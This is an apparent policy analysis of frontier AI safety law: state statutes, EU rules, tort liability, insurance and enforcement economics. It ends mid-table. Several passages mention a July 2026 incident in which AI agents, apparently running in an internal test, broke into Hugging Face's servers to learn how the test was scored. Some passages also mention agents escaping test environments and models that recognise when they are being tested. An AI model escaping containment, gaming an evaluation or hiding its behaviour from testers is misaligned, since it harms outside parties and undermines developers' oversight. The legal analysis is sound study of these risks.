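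Suppose a firm's framework commits it to have outside experts check its safeguards before it releases any model that could help someone build a biological weapon. If the firm releases such a model without the check, the Attorney General can sue for up to $1 million without having to prove that the model harmed anybody. SB 53's penalty clause doesn't mention intent or carelessness, so on its face the state would only need to show that the firm broke a commitment in its framework. SB 53 is stricter than the AI Act in this respect.

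But this strictness gives firms a reason to promise less. The law requires a framework to describe how the firm "approaches" ten subjects, and the firm chooses the approach. It decides which abilities make a model dangerous, how to measure them and what safeguards are enough. It must explain how it reviews those safeguards when deciding whether to release a model, but the law doesn't require it to hold back a model that fails the review. The framework must also cover the use of outside assessors, but the firm decides how much access they get.

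Firms have even more reason to make vague promises when they cannot fully oversee their AI systems. A firm that promises a result, for example that its agents will never leave a test environment, may break the promise despite every reasonable effort and still owe a penalty. Promising an activity, such as reviewing monitoring alerts every day, is safer because the firm controls whether its staff do it. The state could therefore enforce an outcome rule under SB 53 only if the firm had chosen to write one, and firms that understand how unpredictable their models are have good reason not to.

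A firm can also change its framework without anyone's approval. It must review the document at least once a year, and after a material change it has 30 days to publish the new version with a justification. Since the 30 days run from the change, a firm could relax a threshold, release a model that would have failed the old one, and announce the change afterwards. A court might hold the firm to the version that was public at the time of release, but the statute doesn't address this.

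The duty to justify changes still has some value. Before SB 53, a company could quietly drop a voluntary commitment. Now it has to explain the change where employees, customers and journalists can read it, and the law forbids materially misleading statements about how it manages catastrophic risk. These rules put pressure on a firm that cares about its reputation, but they do less to restrain one willing to say openly that competition has forced it to lower its standards.

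SB 53 deals with unreleased models more directly than the AI Act does. A developer's framework must cover catastrophic risk from internal use of its models, including the risk that a model gets around the firm's oversight. The July attack involved this kind of internal use. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses, a large developer must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of such risks. This duty covers only assessments the firm has made, so a firm that failed to consider a danger would have nothing to send about it. The summaries are also exempt from California's public records law, so outsiders cannot check them.

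The Legislature stated that it wanted more transparency, but that "collective safety will depend in part on frontier developers taking due care". SB 53 does not impose a general duty of care. It also does not empower the state to stop a release or order a model's withdrawal, so a firm that has paid its penalty may keep selling the model.

The maximum penalty of $1 million is tiny for the largest firms. A company with annual revenue of $20 billion takes in that much about every 26 minutes. However, the cap applies to each violation, and the statute doesn't define how to count violations. If a firm promises to monitor all its research runs and fails to monitor 200 of them, a court might count one violation or 200. Even for 200 violations, the total penalty could not exceed $200 million, a third of the largest single fine a firm of that size could face under the AI Act.

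Only the Attorney General can seek these penalties, but SB 53 lets some employees sue if the developer punishes them for reporting a danger or a violation. This right covers staff responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. They can sue even if the Attorney General doesn't act, and those who win may recover legal fees. The law also eases their burden of proof. Once an employee shows that the report contributed to the punishment, the firm must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way for legitimate reasons. The staff covered are the people most likely to know about a breach, but engineers outside the safety teams have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

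### New York's new office

The first version of New York's RAISE Act capped penalties at $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that an amendment cut these caps to $1 million and $3 million. The amendment also adopted California's $500 million revenue test. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that Governor Kathy Hochul signed this final version on 27 March 2026. It takes effect on 1 January 2027.

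The amended text, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), repeats most of SB 53, including a firm's duty to follow its own framework. It changes the wording slightly, requiring the framework to describe "in detail" how the firm "handles" each of the ten subjects. This change may matter because the Attorney General can seek a penalty when a firm fails to publish a compliant document. New York could therefore challenge a framework for being too vague, which would be harder in California.

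The larger difference is a new office within the state's Department of Financial Services. It will receive incident reports and risk summaries, and it can write rules to carry out the law. These rules may add reporting or publication requirements, such as requiring firms to send the office their frameworks or supply information after an incident. New York can therefore close gaps in disclosure without new legislation. The statute doesn't expressly allow the office to set an acceptable level of risk or to approve models before release.

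Large developers will pay the office's operating costs in shares that the department sets. A regulator with its own income is less exposed to budget cuts, which are a common cause of weak enforcement. But the office cannot sue for most violations. It must consider passing incident reports to the Attorney General, whose staff would have to take the case.

The office can impose one kind of penalty itself, for failing to file a disclosure statement, after giving notice and holding a hearing. A large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York unless it has filed this statement and paid its share of the costs. The law mainly requires the statement to identify the firm, its offices, its owners and its contacts. A firm that fails to file owes $1,000 a day, or $365,000 for a whole year. That is less than 0.1% of revenue for a firm with $500 million a year, the smallest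 the rule could cover.

New York's act expressly bars private lawsuits over violations. Its amended text also lacks the whistleblower protections in California's law, so employees who report a danger must rely on other laws.

### What Illinois adds

Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, on 6 July 2026, a few days before the attack on Hugging Face. The law requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year to check whether they comply, and failing to commission the audit is a violation. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) singles out the audit requirement, which neither California nor New York has.

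Illinois copied New York's penalties for first and later violations, its disclosure statement and its daily fine. It also charges developers for the cost of administering the law. But incident reports go to the Attorney General as well as the state's emergency management agency, so the official who can sue receives them directly.

Illinois's SB 315 adopts only some of California's protections for employees. It forbids retaliation against the same group of safety staff, but leaves out California's provisions on legal fees and the burden of proof. It also bars private lawsuits over violations of the act, so an employee fired in retaliation would probably have to rely on the state's general Whistleblower Act, which SB 315 leaves intact.

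According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), the law's disclosure statement requirement and employee protections take effect on 1 January 2027, and its framework and audit duties take effect a year later.

| Law | Main duties and type of rule | Enforcer | Maximum penalty | In force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 53 | Documentation and training summary (disclosure); copyright policy (process) | European Commission, through the AI Office | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | 2 August 2025; fines from 2 August 2026 |
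| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Evaluation, risk mitigation and cybersecurity (process); incident reports (disclosure) | As above | As above | As above |
| California SB 53 | Following one's own framework (process); publishing it, transparency reports, risk summaries and incident reports (disclosure) | Attorney General | $1 million per violation | 1 January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | As in California, plus a disclosure statement (disclosure) | Attorney General; the new office for disclosure statements | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation; $1,000 a day for not filing a statement | 1 January 2027 |
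| Illinois SB 315 | As in New York, plus an annual independent audit (process) | Attorney General; the emergency management agency for disclosure statements | As in New York | 1 January 2027; framework and audits from 1 January 2028 |

The table contains no outcome rules. The EU's duties to mitigate systemic risks and keep a model secure come closest, because the Commission could judge whether a firm's protections were adequate as well as whether it had a plan. Even under these duties, a harmful result would be evidence of a breach rather than the breach itself.

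### State laws and federal power

Lawyers disagree about whether the three state laws amount to a single system. Levi and colleagues call them part of an emerging patchwork, while Davis Wright Tremaine argues that they have effectively created a national standard. The statutes mostly support the second view. They define a frontier model, a large developer, catastrophic risk and a critical safety incident in nearly identical terms, so a framework written for one state should largely satisfy the others. Where the laws differ, a firm that operates in all three states will usually find it simplest to follow the strictest law. The similar definitions also create shared weaknesses, since a dangerous event that falls outside California's definition of an incident will almost certainly fall outside the other two.

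Congress could replace these state laws with a federal one. President Donald Trump signed an executive order aimed at state AI regulation in December 2025, days before Hochul signed the original RAISE Act, according to the National Law Review. But an executive order cannot repeal a state statute, and Congress had not passed a comparable law by the time Illinois acted. When Pritzker signed SB 315, he complained that Congress and the president had been unwilling to pass similar legislation, the Daily Herald reports.

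SB 53 does not apply where federal law pre-empts it, which would be true even if the act did not say so. It also does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a developer and a federal body. The contract exception could become important because federal agencies are potential customers of these firms and can sign contracts without a vote in Congress.

All three states have also prepared for a federal reporting system. California and New York may accept incident reports made under federal rules at least as strict as their own. Illinois would let a firm satisfy its whole act by following federal rules, but only if those rules require comparable independent audits. These provisions could spare firms duplicate paperwork while keeping a minimum standard in each state. A federal law that simply cancelled the state laws would remove that minimum.

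The federal government has so far preferred a voluntary agreement. On 29 September 2026, Trump and the heads of six technology companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it is not legally enforceable, so a company that never hires the auditor breaks no law. From 2028, however, a large developer in Illinois could face a penalty of up to $1 million for failing to hire one.

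State law may still make the accord somewhat enforceable, if indirectly, because SB 53 bans misleading statements about catastrophic risk. If a developer breaks the promises it made at the White House but tells the public that it is keeping them, California could sue it for the false statement.

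## Can the law hold a firm responsible for behaviour it did not intend or foresee?

The four AI statutes penalise developers for neglecting their duties, whether or not anybody is harmed. People who are harmed must mostly rely on tort law, which is much older. It lets a victim sue whoever caused an injury or loss, and it applies to AI developers without new legislation. Under negligence, a firm pays only if it failed to take reasonable care, whereas under strict liability it pays for the harm it causes however careful it was.

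Making a developer pay for something its model did unprompted seems unfair, because the firm did not want the model to do it, could not have predicted it and perhaps could not have prevented it. It also seems pointless, because a penalty can only change conduct that the firm controls. If these objections are right, the law can require less of developers the less they understand their models.

### The decision to run the system

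American courts rejected the fairness argument for some activities long before AI. They apply strict liability to activities they consider abnormally dangerous, meaning uncommon activities that create large risks even when people are careful. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, the law professor Weil gives the examples of blasting with dynamite and keeping a pet tiger. A tiger's owner cannot always control the animal, but chose to keep it. Weil thinks frontier AI development deserves similar treatment.

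Compensation also differs from punishment. If the developer doesn't bear the loss, it falls on the victim, who had even less control over the model and earned nothing from it. The objection is stronger against fines and criminal penalties, which imply that the firm did something wrong.

Abungu (2026) argues in *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable* that developers should not be able to use the unpredictability of their AI systems to escape liability. He holds them responsible for it because they made the systems opaque by choosing accuracy and efficiency over designs that people could understand and predict. This overstates how much choice developers have. Nobody knows how to build a model that is as capable as today's best and also fully predictable, so the choice may be between an opaque model and a much weaker one. But a firm that builds the opaque model still chooses to build it and decides how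 to use it.

For a similar reason, liability can change what a developer does even if the developer cannot predict its agents' next action. The developer can still run fewer agents, give them less time, cut off their internet access or postpone the project. It makes these decisions before anything goes wrong, and it will make them differently if it expects to pay for accidents.

### How strict liability affects care

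In *The Judgment Proof Problem*, Shavell (1986) gives a simple model of how much a firm spends on preventing accidents. The firm spends an amount *x* on care, which lowers the probability *p(x)* of an accident that would cause a loss *L*. The best level of care for society minimises *x + p(x)L*, the cost of care plus the expected harm. A firm under strict liability that can pay for any accident bears both, so it chooses that level out of self-interest. It needs to know roughly how much a precaution reduces the chance of an accident, but not how the accident would happen.

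Strict liability also affects whether the firm runs the activity at all. Even a careful firm causes some accidents, and under strict liability it pays for them. If the expected cost of those accidents exceeds the profit, the firm will give up the activity. Under negligence, a firm that takes due care pays nothing for the accidents that remain, so it may carry on with an activity that does more harm than good. This difference matters for AI developers because they cannot fully oversee their systems, so some risk remains even when they take every known precaution.

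Strict liability may also lead firms to discover new precautions. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, points out that negligence law only requires firms to adopt established safety practices. A firm that must pay for accidents even if it followed those practices has a reason to look for better ones, and may, for example, find it worth paying researchers to invent better tests.

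All of this assumes that the firm takes the danger seriously. A developer whose managers are convinced their model is harmless will expect to pay nothing, so the threat of liability will not make it more careful.

### When the harm is larger than the firm

A firm is "judgment-proof" if it cannot pay the full amount a court orders. Shavell shows that such a firm treats any liability above its assets as equal to its assets. Someone with $30,000 loses the same amount whether the court orders them to pay $30,000 or $100,000.

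Suppose an AI developer has $20 billion to lose, and its model has a 1% chance of causing $50 billion of harm. The developer could reduce that chance to 0.1% by spending $300 million. The table shows the expected costs under strict liability.

| | Without the precaution | With the precaution |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of the precaution | $0 | $300 million |
| Expected harm to society | $500 million | $50 million |
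| **Total cost to society** | **$500 million** | **$350 million** |
| Expected payment by the firm | $200 million | $20 million |
| **Total cost to the firm** | **$200 million** | **$320 million** |

The precaution costs $300 million and prevents $450 million of expected harm, so it is worthwhile for society. But it saves the firm only $180 million, because the firm would never pay more than $20 billion of the damage. The firm therefore doesn't take the precaution. Doubling the damages a court could award would make no difference, since the firm could not pay them either.

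The firm may also run the model when it should not. If the project earns $300 million before these costs, society would be better off without it, because even the safer version costs society $350 million. But the firm expects a $100 million profit from running the project without the precaution.

Shavell finds that this problem is somewhat smaller under negligence, because a firm that takes due care escapes liability entirely. In the example, the precaution would save the firm its whole expected payment of $200 million under negligence, compared with $180 million under strict liability. Both are less than the precaution's $300 million cost, so the firm declines under either rule. It would need about $33 billion at stake to take the precaution under strict liability, and $30 billion under negligence. Shavell's model treats precautions as effort, but a later analysis, *On the Judgment Proof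 Problem*, finds that strict liability can produce more care than negligence when precautions cost money.

The largest developers could pay for most accidents, including many that would count as catastrophic under the American state laws. The problem is more serious for smaller developers and for the most extreme harms. A large company could also create the problem deliberately by putting a risky project into a subsidiary with few assets. One response Shavell mentions is for courts to make the subsidiary's owners pay.

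### Does the exact act have to be foreseeable?

In an American negligence case, the victim must show that the firm owed them a duty of care, that it breached this duty and that the breach caused the harm. Abungu explains that a court can consider foreseeability when deciding duty, breach or "proximate cause", the requirement that the harm not be too remote from the carelessness. A victim can therefore lose on any of these points if the court decides that nobody could have foreseen what the AI system did.

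The outcome may depend on how broadly the court describes the event. In a case about the July 2026 attack, OpenAI could describe hundreds of agents working together to learn how a test was scored, while Hugging Face could describe a break-in during a test of hacking ability. Both descriptions are accurate, but only Hugging Face's broader one makes the attack sound foreseeable.

Most scholars who have written on the question think a firm should be liable if it could have foreseen the kind of harm that occurred. According to Abungu, Weil would hold a developer liable if it could reasonably have anticipated the general risk. Herbosch (2025), in *Liability for AI Agents*, similarly asks whether a reasonable developer or user could have foreseen the category of harm. This seems right, because firms take precautions against kinds of accidents. Properly isolating a test environment, for example,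 protects against every break-in launched from it, including those whose motive nobody would have guessed. But judges may disagree about how broad a category should be, so two courts could reach opposite conclusions about the same accident.

To remove some of this uncertainty at the duty stage, Abungu proposes that courts treat it as foreseeable in general that autonomous agents may injure people through misalignment, malfunction or misuse. Judges usually decide whether a duty exists, so a judge who takes a narrow view of foreseeability could dismiss a case before a jury hears it and before the victim can obtain the developer's records. Abungu would leave detailed examination of the facts to the questions of breach and proximate cause, so a developer would still not be liable for a freak accident.

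His proposal covers only personal injury, so it would not have helped Hugging Face, whose losses were economic. Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, goes further. He thinks developers should owe a duty of care for economic and emotional harm when a model does something closely analogous to serious human wrongdoing, such as theft or deceit. An unauthorised intrusion into another company's servers seems to qualify.

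Even under a broad view of foreseeability, the victim must also prove that the firm was careless. After the July attack, a victim could point to the monitoring tools that OpenAI had but did not use. Carelessness would be much harder to prove if a developer had run every available test and the model had behaved well in all of them before causing harm.

Ramakrishnan suggests a "malfunction doctrine" for behaviour that the developer did not intend or foresee. If a model does something that would be a crime or an intentional wrong if a person did it, or that clearly falls short of what people may expect of a safe product, a jury could infer that the developer was negligent without further proof. A court could go further and make the developer prove that it was careful. The reasoning is that an egregious failure usually means that the firm either missed a precaution that would have revealed the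 danger or knew of the danger and released the model anyway. This is less convincing for models that recognise when they are being tested, since a careful developer might take every available precaution and still not discover the danger. Letting that developer rebut the inference would protect it but leave the victim without compensation.

Product liability is sometimes stricter than negligence, but it has limits too. *How Should AI Liability Work*, an essay on American law, notes that an influential 1998 guide for judges moved claims about defective designs towards weighing risks against benefits, which is closer to negligence. Product liability is also poorly suited to harm from models that a firm uses internally and never sells. According to the ALI Adviser's summary of Ramakrishnan's article, only negligence is broad enough to cover all the ways developers may cause serious harm, including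 through internal use. The July attack came from an internal test, so the victim of a similar attack in future would probably have to rely on negligence.

### California bars one excuse

A developer might argue that its AI system, not the company, caused the harm. This argument has some legal basis, because a court may treat an unforeseeable event between a defendant's carelessness and the injury as a "superseding cause" that frees the defendant from liability. *The Foreseeability of Human–Artificial Intelligence Interactions* describes how a developer could apply this doctrine to a system that kept learning after release.

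Since 1 January 2026, California has barred the simplest argument a firm could make against being held responsible. Under section 1714.46 of its Civil Code, a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system that allegedly harmed the plaintiff may not argue that "the artificial intelligence autonomously caused the harm" (Public.Law, *Civil Code section 1714.46*). The bill passed the State Assembly by 70 votes to 1, according to the California Legislature's analysis.

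California no longer lets a developer defend itself by saying that the AI acted on its own, but it doesn't make developers strictly liable. Under the state's general rule, which the California Senate Judiciary Committee cites in its analysis, people are responsible for injuries caused by their "want of ordinary care or skill", and the plaintiff still has to prove that lack of care. FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code* shows that defendants may also still present evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of others, so a developer can argue that nobody could have foreseen what the AI would do. The law firm Baker Botts calls the ban narrow but targeted. The ban's main benefit is that the developer, the business that adapted the system and the business that used it cannot all blame the software, though they can still blame one another.

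Texas's Responsible AI Governance Act, also in force since 1 January 2026, forbids developing or deploying AI for certain purposes, such as intentionally encouraging people to harm themselves or commit crimes. The National Law Review explains that liability depends on the intent behind the system rather than how people use it. A developer whose agent attacks a company against the developer's wishes would therefore not break this law, however careless the developer had been. Colorado also retreated from regulating carelessness in May 2026, when it replaced an AI law that imposed general duties of care on developers with a narrower law on automated decisions.

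### Europe's abandoned directive

In September 2022, the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive that would have made negligence claims over AI easier to prove while still requiring fault. Courts could have ordered firms to disclose evidence about high-risk systems. If a victim showed that a firm had breached a relevant duty of care, courts could have presumed, under certain conditions, that the breach caused the AI system's harmful output. The firm could then have tried to disprove this.

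The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and formally withdrew it later that year. Victims who want to sue a developer for negligence in Europe must therefore rely on national law, and the rules on proof differ between countries.

The EU adopted a new Product Liability Directive in 2024, which expressly treats software, including AI, as a product. It applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and doesn't require victims to prove that the manufacturer was careless. It also lets courts presume that a product was defective when technical complexity makes the defect excessively difficult to prove. However, only individuals can claim compensation under the directive, for harms such as injury, property damage and loss of personal data, so a company in Hugging Face's position could not use it.

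The directive also lets a manufacturer escape liability if the state of scientific and technical knowledge at the time did not allow anyone to discover the defect, although member states may restrict this defence. The defence is demanding because it depends on what anyone could have discovered, not on what the firm knew. A developer whose model behaved well in every known test might be able to rely on it, but a developer that left its monitoring tools switched off could not if those tools would have revealed the defect.

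### Paying for disasters that did not happen

Weil has the most developed proposal for strict AI liability in the United States, and he accepts that ordinary damages cannot deter harms too large for any firm to pay for. He would make firms pay for these risks when a smaller accident reveals them. Courts would award punitive damages on top of compensation, based on how much worse the accident could have been.

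He imagines an AI system that runs a clinical trial and recruits patients by deceiving and coercing them. A hundred participants each suffer $100,000 of harm, so compensation comes to $10 million. Suppose the court finds that using this system also created a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. The expected cost of that risk is $2 billion, so each participant would receive another $20 million. The developer would then pay for the risk before any catastrophe happened, while it still had the money.

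Weil acknowledges that courts normally require malice or recklessness for punitive damages, and that they hesitate to award a high multiple of the compensation. In his example, the punitive damages are 200 times the compensation. He also acknowledges that somebody has to estimate the 0.2%. He replies that regulators must make similar estimates, and that a jury would at least know how the system had failed. This is true, but the amount is extremely sensitive to the estimate. If one expert put the chance at 0.2% and another at 0.002%, the punitive damages would be either $2 billion or $20 million, and there may be no evidence to settle which is right.

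The proposal also depends on small accidents happening before large ones. If developers think small accidents are unlikely to come first, they have little reason to fear punitive damages. They might also prevent the small accidents without reducing the larger danger, as Weil concedes in an online discussion. He would therefore limit punitive damages to cases where the best ways of preventing the small accident would also have reduced the risk of a catastrophe.

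Ramakrishnan objects to strict liability itself. Much of the benefit from a powerful model goes to people who never pay the developer, so a firm that had to pay for all the harm might withhold models that would do more good than harm. For instance, a model that finds software flaws helps attackers, but it may help defenders more. Negligence allows a court to weigh these benefits. Weil answers that governments should reward useful research with grants, tax credits and prizes, instead of letting developers pass their risks on to others. Ramakrishnan thinks a subsidy precise enough to do this is unlikely to become law.

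Limiting strict liability to abnormally dangerous abilities would avoid some of this problem, but Ramakrishnan doubts it would work in court. Judges have generally refused to apply the doctrine to sellers of dangerous goods, as opposed to users, and they are reluctant to apply it to common activities. As more firms build models with dangerous abilities, the activity will become harder to call uncommon.

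### Can insurers make developers careful?

A state could also require developers to carry insurance. Weil proposes that the required coverage rise with a model's dangerous capabilities. A developer could then deploy a model only if it found a policy it could afford or had enough capital to cover the risk itself. It would start paying for the risk when it deployed the model rather than after an accident.

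In the earlier example, an insurer that covered the full $50 billion would need a premium of about $500 million without the precaution and $50 million with it, ignoring its own costs and profit. The developer would save $450 million in premiums by spending $300 million, so it would take the precaution. The requirement would solve the judgment-proof problem completely.

Compulsory insurance encourages a developer to take precautions only if the insurer can tell whether it has taken them. If the insurer can't tell, it will charge the same premium either way, and a fully insured developer will have no financial reason to be careful. Shavell shows that compulsory insurance can then make developers less careful, because an uninsured firm would at least risk its own assets.

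Insurers would find it hard to observe how much care a frontier developer takes. They could fairly easily check whether it had isolated its test environment or installed monitoring software, but it would be much harder to judge whether staff took alerts seriously or whether good test results meant that a model was safe. Insurers would also usually see far less of a developer's records than the outside investigators of the July attack did. They could cover only part of the loss so that the developer still had something to lose, but the developer would again ignore any harm that neither it nor the insurer would pay for.

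The government could instead require developers to hold a minimum amount of capital, which would give them more to lose and would not depend on an insurer's judgement. But such a rule may exclude firms with few assets from activities they ought to carry on, as Shavell (2005) argues in *Minimum Asset Requirements and Compulsory Liability Insurance*. For AI, it would favour the largest developers, even over smaller firms that were more careful.

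The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 requires American nuclear operators to buy insurance up to a limit and caps their liability there, so the public bears the risk of damage above that limit. Weil rejects this model for AI. He argues that regulators know how to make a nuclear plant safe, so they can control the risk that the operator doesn't pay for, but nobody knows how to make arbitrarily capable AI systems safe.

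### What process duties can add

Process duties largely avoid the fairness objection, because they require only what a firm is able to do. They can also influence firms too poor to be deterred by lawsuits, since the state can enforce them before anyone is hurt. But they do less to discourage dangerous projects, because a firm that follows the rules doesn't pay for the harm it still causes.

*Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1983) argues that the choice between liability and regulation depends on four things: who knows more about the risk, whether firms could pay for the harm, whether they would face a lawsuit, and what each system costs to run. For frontier AI, these factors don't all favour the same approach. Developers know more than regulators, which favours liability, but extreme harms could exceed what any firm can pay, which favours regulation. Victims may also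 not know whom to sue, as Hugging Face did not at first.

Liability has a cost advantage over regulation, especially where enforcement is weak. Shavell (2012) notes that courts examine a firm's care under negligence only after harm occurs, while regulators must check firms that may never cause any. Victims also have their own reasons to sue, so a case can go ahead even if the Attorney General has other priorities. Shavell's *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* concludes that using both is usually better than relying on either alone, because regulators lack knowledge and liability loses force when firms escape lawsuits or cannot pay.

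Frontier AI provides another reason to combine liability with regulation. Ramakrishnan warns that liability discourages developers from investigating and disclosing new risks, although society depends on them to discover those risks. If an internal report warned that a model might attack outside systems, a victim's lawyers could use it to show that a later attack was foreseeable and that the firm knew of the risk. A firm that never investigated would leave less evidence. Ramakrishnan concludes that judges cannot fix this by adjusting liability rules, and that government or neutral experts must have the power to ensure that developers investigate properly.

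Some proposals would reward such investigation with protection from lawsuits. *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (Haykel, 2025) discusses immunity for firms that adopt measures such as outside audits and disclosure, and no-fault schemes that compensate victims without establishing blame. Immunity would remove one reason to avoid looking for problems. But it would also remove the threat of a lawsuit from a firm that met the formal conditions and ignored what it found, which would be a serious loss if regulators rarely checked.

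Legal duties to follow set procedures can make lawsuits easier to win. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) argues that voluntary AI standards already have legal force in the United States, because courts judge negligence by what is reasonable and not merely by what is common in an industry. Published safety frameworks could have a similar effect. If a developer promised in its framework to review monitoring alerts every day and didn't, a person harmed by its model could use the broken promise as evidence of negligence. The failure might cost the firm far more in damages than in state penalties, but that risk also gives its lawyers another reason to keep the promises vague.

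## When do small or unlikely penalties change what firms do?

Economists usually assume that firms treat fines like any other business cost. In *Crime and Punishment*, first published in 1968, Becker (1974) applied this idea to every kind of offence, from murder to tax evasion. He assumed that people break the law when they expect to gain more from it than from using their time and money elsewhere. On this assumption, offenders need not have unusual motives, and the state can influence them by changing either the size of the punishment or its likelihood.

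### The expected penalty

Suppose a breach is worth *Y* to the offender, the punishment is equivalent to losing a sum *f*, and the probability of conviction is *p*. The offender keeps *Y* if nothing happens and is left with *Y – f* if convicted. Becker writes the value of the gamble as

*pU(Y – f) + (1 – p)U(Y)*,

where *U* measures how much the offender values each outcome. For a firm that cares only about its average profit, this reduces to *Y – pf*. The breach pays whenever *Y* is larger than *pf*, which is the expected penalty.

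In *Implementing Environmental Regulation*, a survey of the economics of enforcement, Heyes (2000) explains that a firm complies if compliance costs no more than the expected penalty, which is the chance of an inspection multiplied by the fine. Firms have different costs, so a slightly higher fine persuades only those whose costs were just above the old expected penalty. Duties within one firm also differ in cost, so a small fine can be enough to make a developer carry out its cheap duties while it neglects the expensive ones.

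In Becker's model, doubling the fine and halving the chance of conviction leaves the expected penalty unchanged. But catching offenders takes police, lawyers and judges, whereas a larger fine costs the state almost nothing. If offenders respond only to the expected penalty, the cheapest policy is to punish very few of them very heavily. Legislatures rarely go that far. Heyes quotes the economist Winston Harrington's explanation that "severe but rarely used penalties might seem capricious and unfair". The American AI laws rule this out by capping fines, so the states that passed them can deter more breaches only by hiring the staff needed to raise the chance of punishment.

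### When care only partly works

Becker's offender chooses whether to commit the offence. A developer often chooses only how careful to be, and its system may then break a rule anyway. Suppose a precaution costs *c* and lowers the probability of a breach from *b₀* to *b₁*. If the authorities punish a breach with probability *q* and the penalty is *F*, the firm expects to pay *b₀qF* without the precaution and *c + b₁qF* with it. The precaution saves the firm money only if

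*c < q × F × d*,

where *d = b₀ – b₁* is how far the precaution lowers the chance of a breach.

A firm fully controls whether it publishes a safety framework, so publishing cuts its chance of breaching that duty from 100% to 0%, and *d* is 1. Keeping agents inside a test environment is harder. Suppose a firm has promised in its framework to do so, and better isolation would cut the chance of an escape from 50% to 20%. Then *d* is 0.3. The table shows the most a firm would spend on each duty to avoid the penalty if the authorities punish one breach in ten.

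| Penalty | Duty the firm fully controls (*d* = 1) | Duty it partly controls (*d* = 0.3) |
|---|---|---|
| $1 million | $100,000 | $30,000 |
| $600 million | $60 million | $18 million |

A developer can write and publish a framework for about $100,000, but $30,000 would not pay one engineer for a year. With the larger penalty, the firm has reason to fund a substantial monitoring team even for the duty it only partly controls.

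Weak penalties therefore influence paperwork more easily than behaviour. The real gap is probably wider than in the table, because anyone can see that a framework is missing from a company's website, while an escape inside a private test is harder to detect. If the chance of punishment were 90% for the missing framework and 2% for the escape, the $1 million penalty would justify spending $900,000 on the framework and $6,000 on isolation. A firm could arrive at symbolic compliance this way without intending to deceive anyone.

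By the same arithmetic, monitoring can raise a firm's expected penalty. Suppose monitoring cuts the chance of a breach from 50% to 20%, but the records it creates raise the chance that a breach is punished from 10% to 30%. The expected penalty rises from 5% to 6% of *F*. The firm would lose money by monitoring even if monitoring were free, and a larger fine would increase the loss. The state can correct this by punishing firms less for breaches they find and report, or by penalising the failure to monitor.

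Heyes describes a similar problem with factories, which can spend money to make themselves harder to inspect. For example, a firm can add clean but useless sections to a plant so that an inspector is less likely to sample the dirty one. In his model, more frequent inspections or larger fines encourage this spending and can leave the environment worse off, while more thorough inspections discourage it. An AI developer could do the same much more cheaply by keeping fewer logs. A regulator with few staff would therefore do better to examine one training run in depth than to send every developer a short questionnaire.

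### Fines compared with revenue

The $600 million in the table is the largest fine the EU could impose on a developer with a turnover of $20 billion. OpenAI's annualised revenue passed that level in 2025, according to its finance chief, quoted in *OpenAI's ARR reached over $20 billion in 2025, CFO says* (Sherwood News, 2026). *OpenAI's annual recurring revenue nears $70B* (Axios, 2026) put the figure at almost $70 billion in September 2026, but this came from unnamed sources and is unconfirmed. A turnover of $70 billion would raise the EU's maximum fine to $2.1 billion.

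SB 53's cap of $1 million per violation would be about 0.005% of the lower revenue figure and 0.0014% of the higher one. Unlike a penalty set as a percentage of revenue, a fixed cap becomes smaller relative to revenue as a firm grows. The gain from a breach probably grows with revenue too, so the cap would deter less over time.

However, firms fight large fines harder, so multiplying the EU's maximum fine by a fixed chance of punishment overstates its effect. Heyes quotes William Reilly, then head of the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), as saying that firms contested four out of every five of his decisions in court. If a developer facing a $600 million fine hired enough lawyers to cut the chance of paying from 10% to 2%, the expected penalty would fall from $60 million to $12 million, which is still 120 times the $100,000 expected under SB 53.

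Heyes also reports a model by Kambhu in which firms can clean up or pay lawyers to reduce their fines. When the state tightens the standard, firms that were already breaking it spend more on lawyers and clean up less. The result depends on Kambhu's particular assumptions, but it is a reason for the AI Office to begin with duties whose breach is hard to dispute, such as handing over documents, rather than duties like "adequate" cybersecurity.

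### Why firms comply although fines are rare

Many firms seem to obey weakly enforced laws, although the simple formula predicts that most will ignore them. *Regulatory dealing* describes how, in American environmental law, the EPA rarely pursues the violations it sees, and the firms it does pursue can expect a penalty well below the cost of compliance, yet firms still comply a significant part of the time. Economists call this the Harrington paradox, after Harrington, who proposed an explanation in 1988.

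His model divides firms into a lenient group, which the regulator rarely inspects and fines lightly for violations, and a strict group, which it inspects often and fines heavily. If an inspector catches a firm in the lenient group violating the rules, the regulator moves it to the strict group. The firm can return only if an inspector later finds it complying, and even then only with some probability. Firms therefore comply partly to escape the regulator's attention in future.

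In an example from *An Experimental Study of Compliance and Leverage in Auditing and Regulatory Enforcement* (Cason and Gangadharan, 2006), complying costs a firm 200 per period. The lenient group faces a 20% chance of inspection and a fine of 50, and the strict group faces a 50% chance and a fine of 300. The expected fine for violating is only 150 even in the strict group, so a firm that considered only the current period would violate in both groups. But if an inspector finds a firm in the strict group complying, it has a 90% chance of returning to the lenient group. Complying in the strict group costs 50 more than the expected fine, and it gives the firm a 45% chance of moving to a group where violating costs only 10 per period on average.

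Their equations give the total expected cost for a firm that starts in the strict group and values each period at 90% of the one before:

| The firm's policy | Total expected cost |
|---|---|
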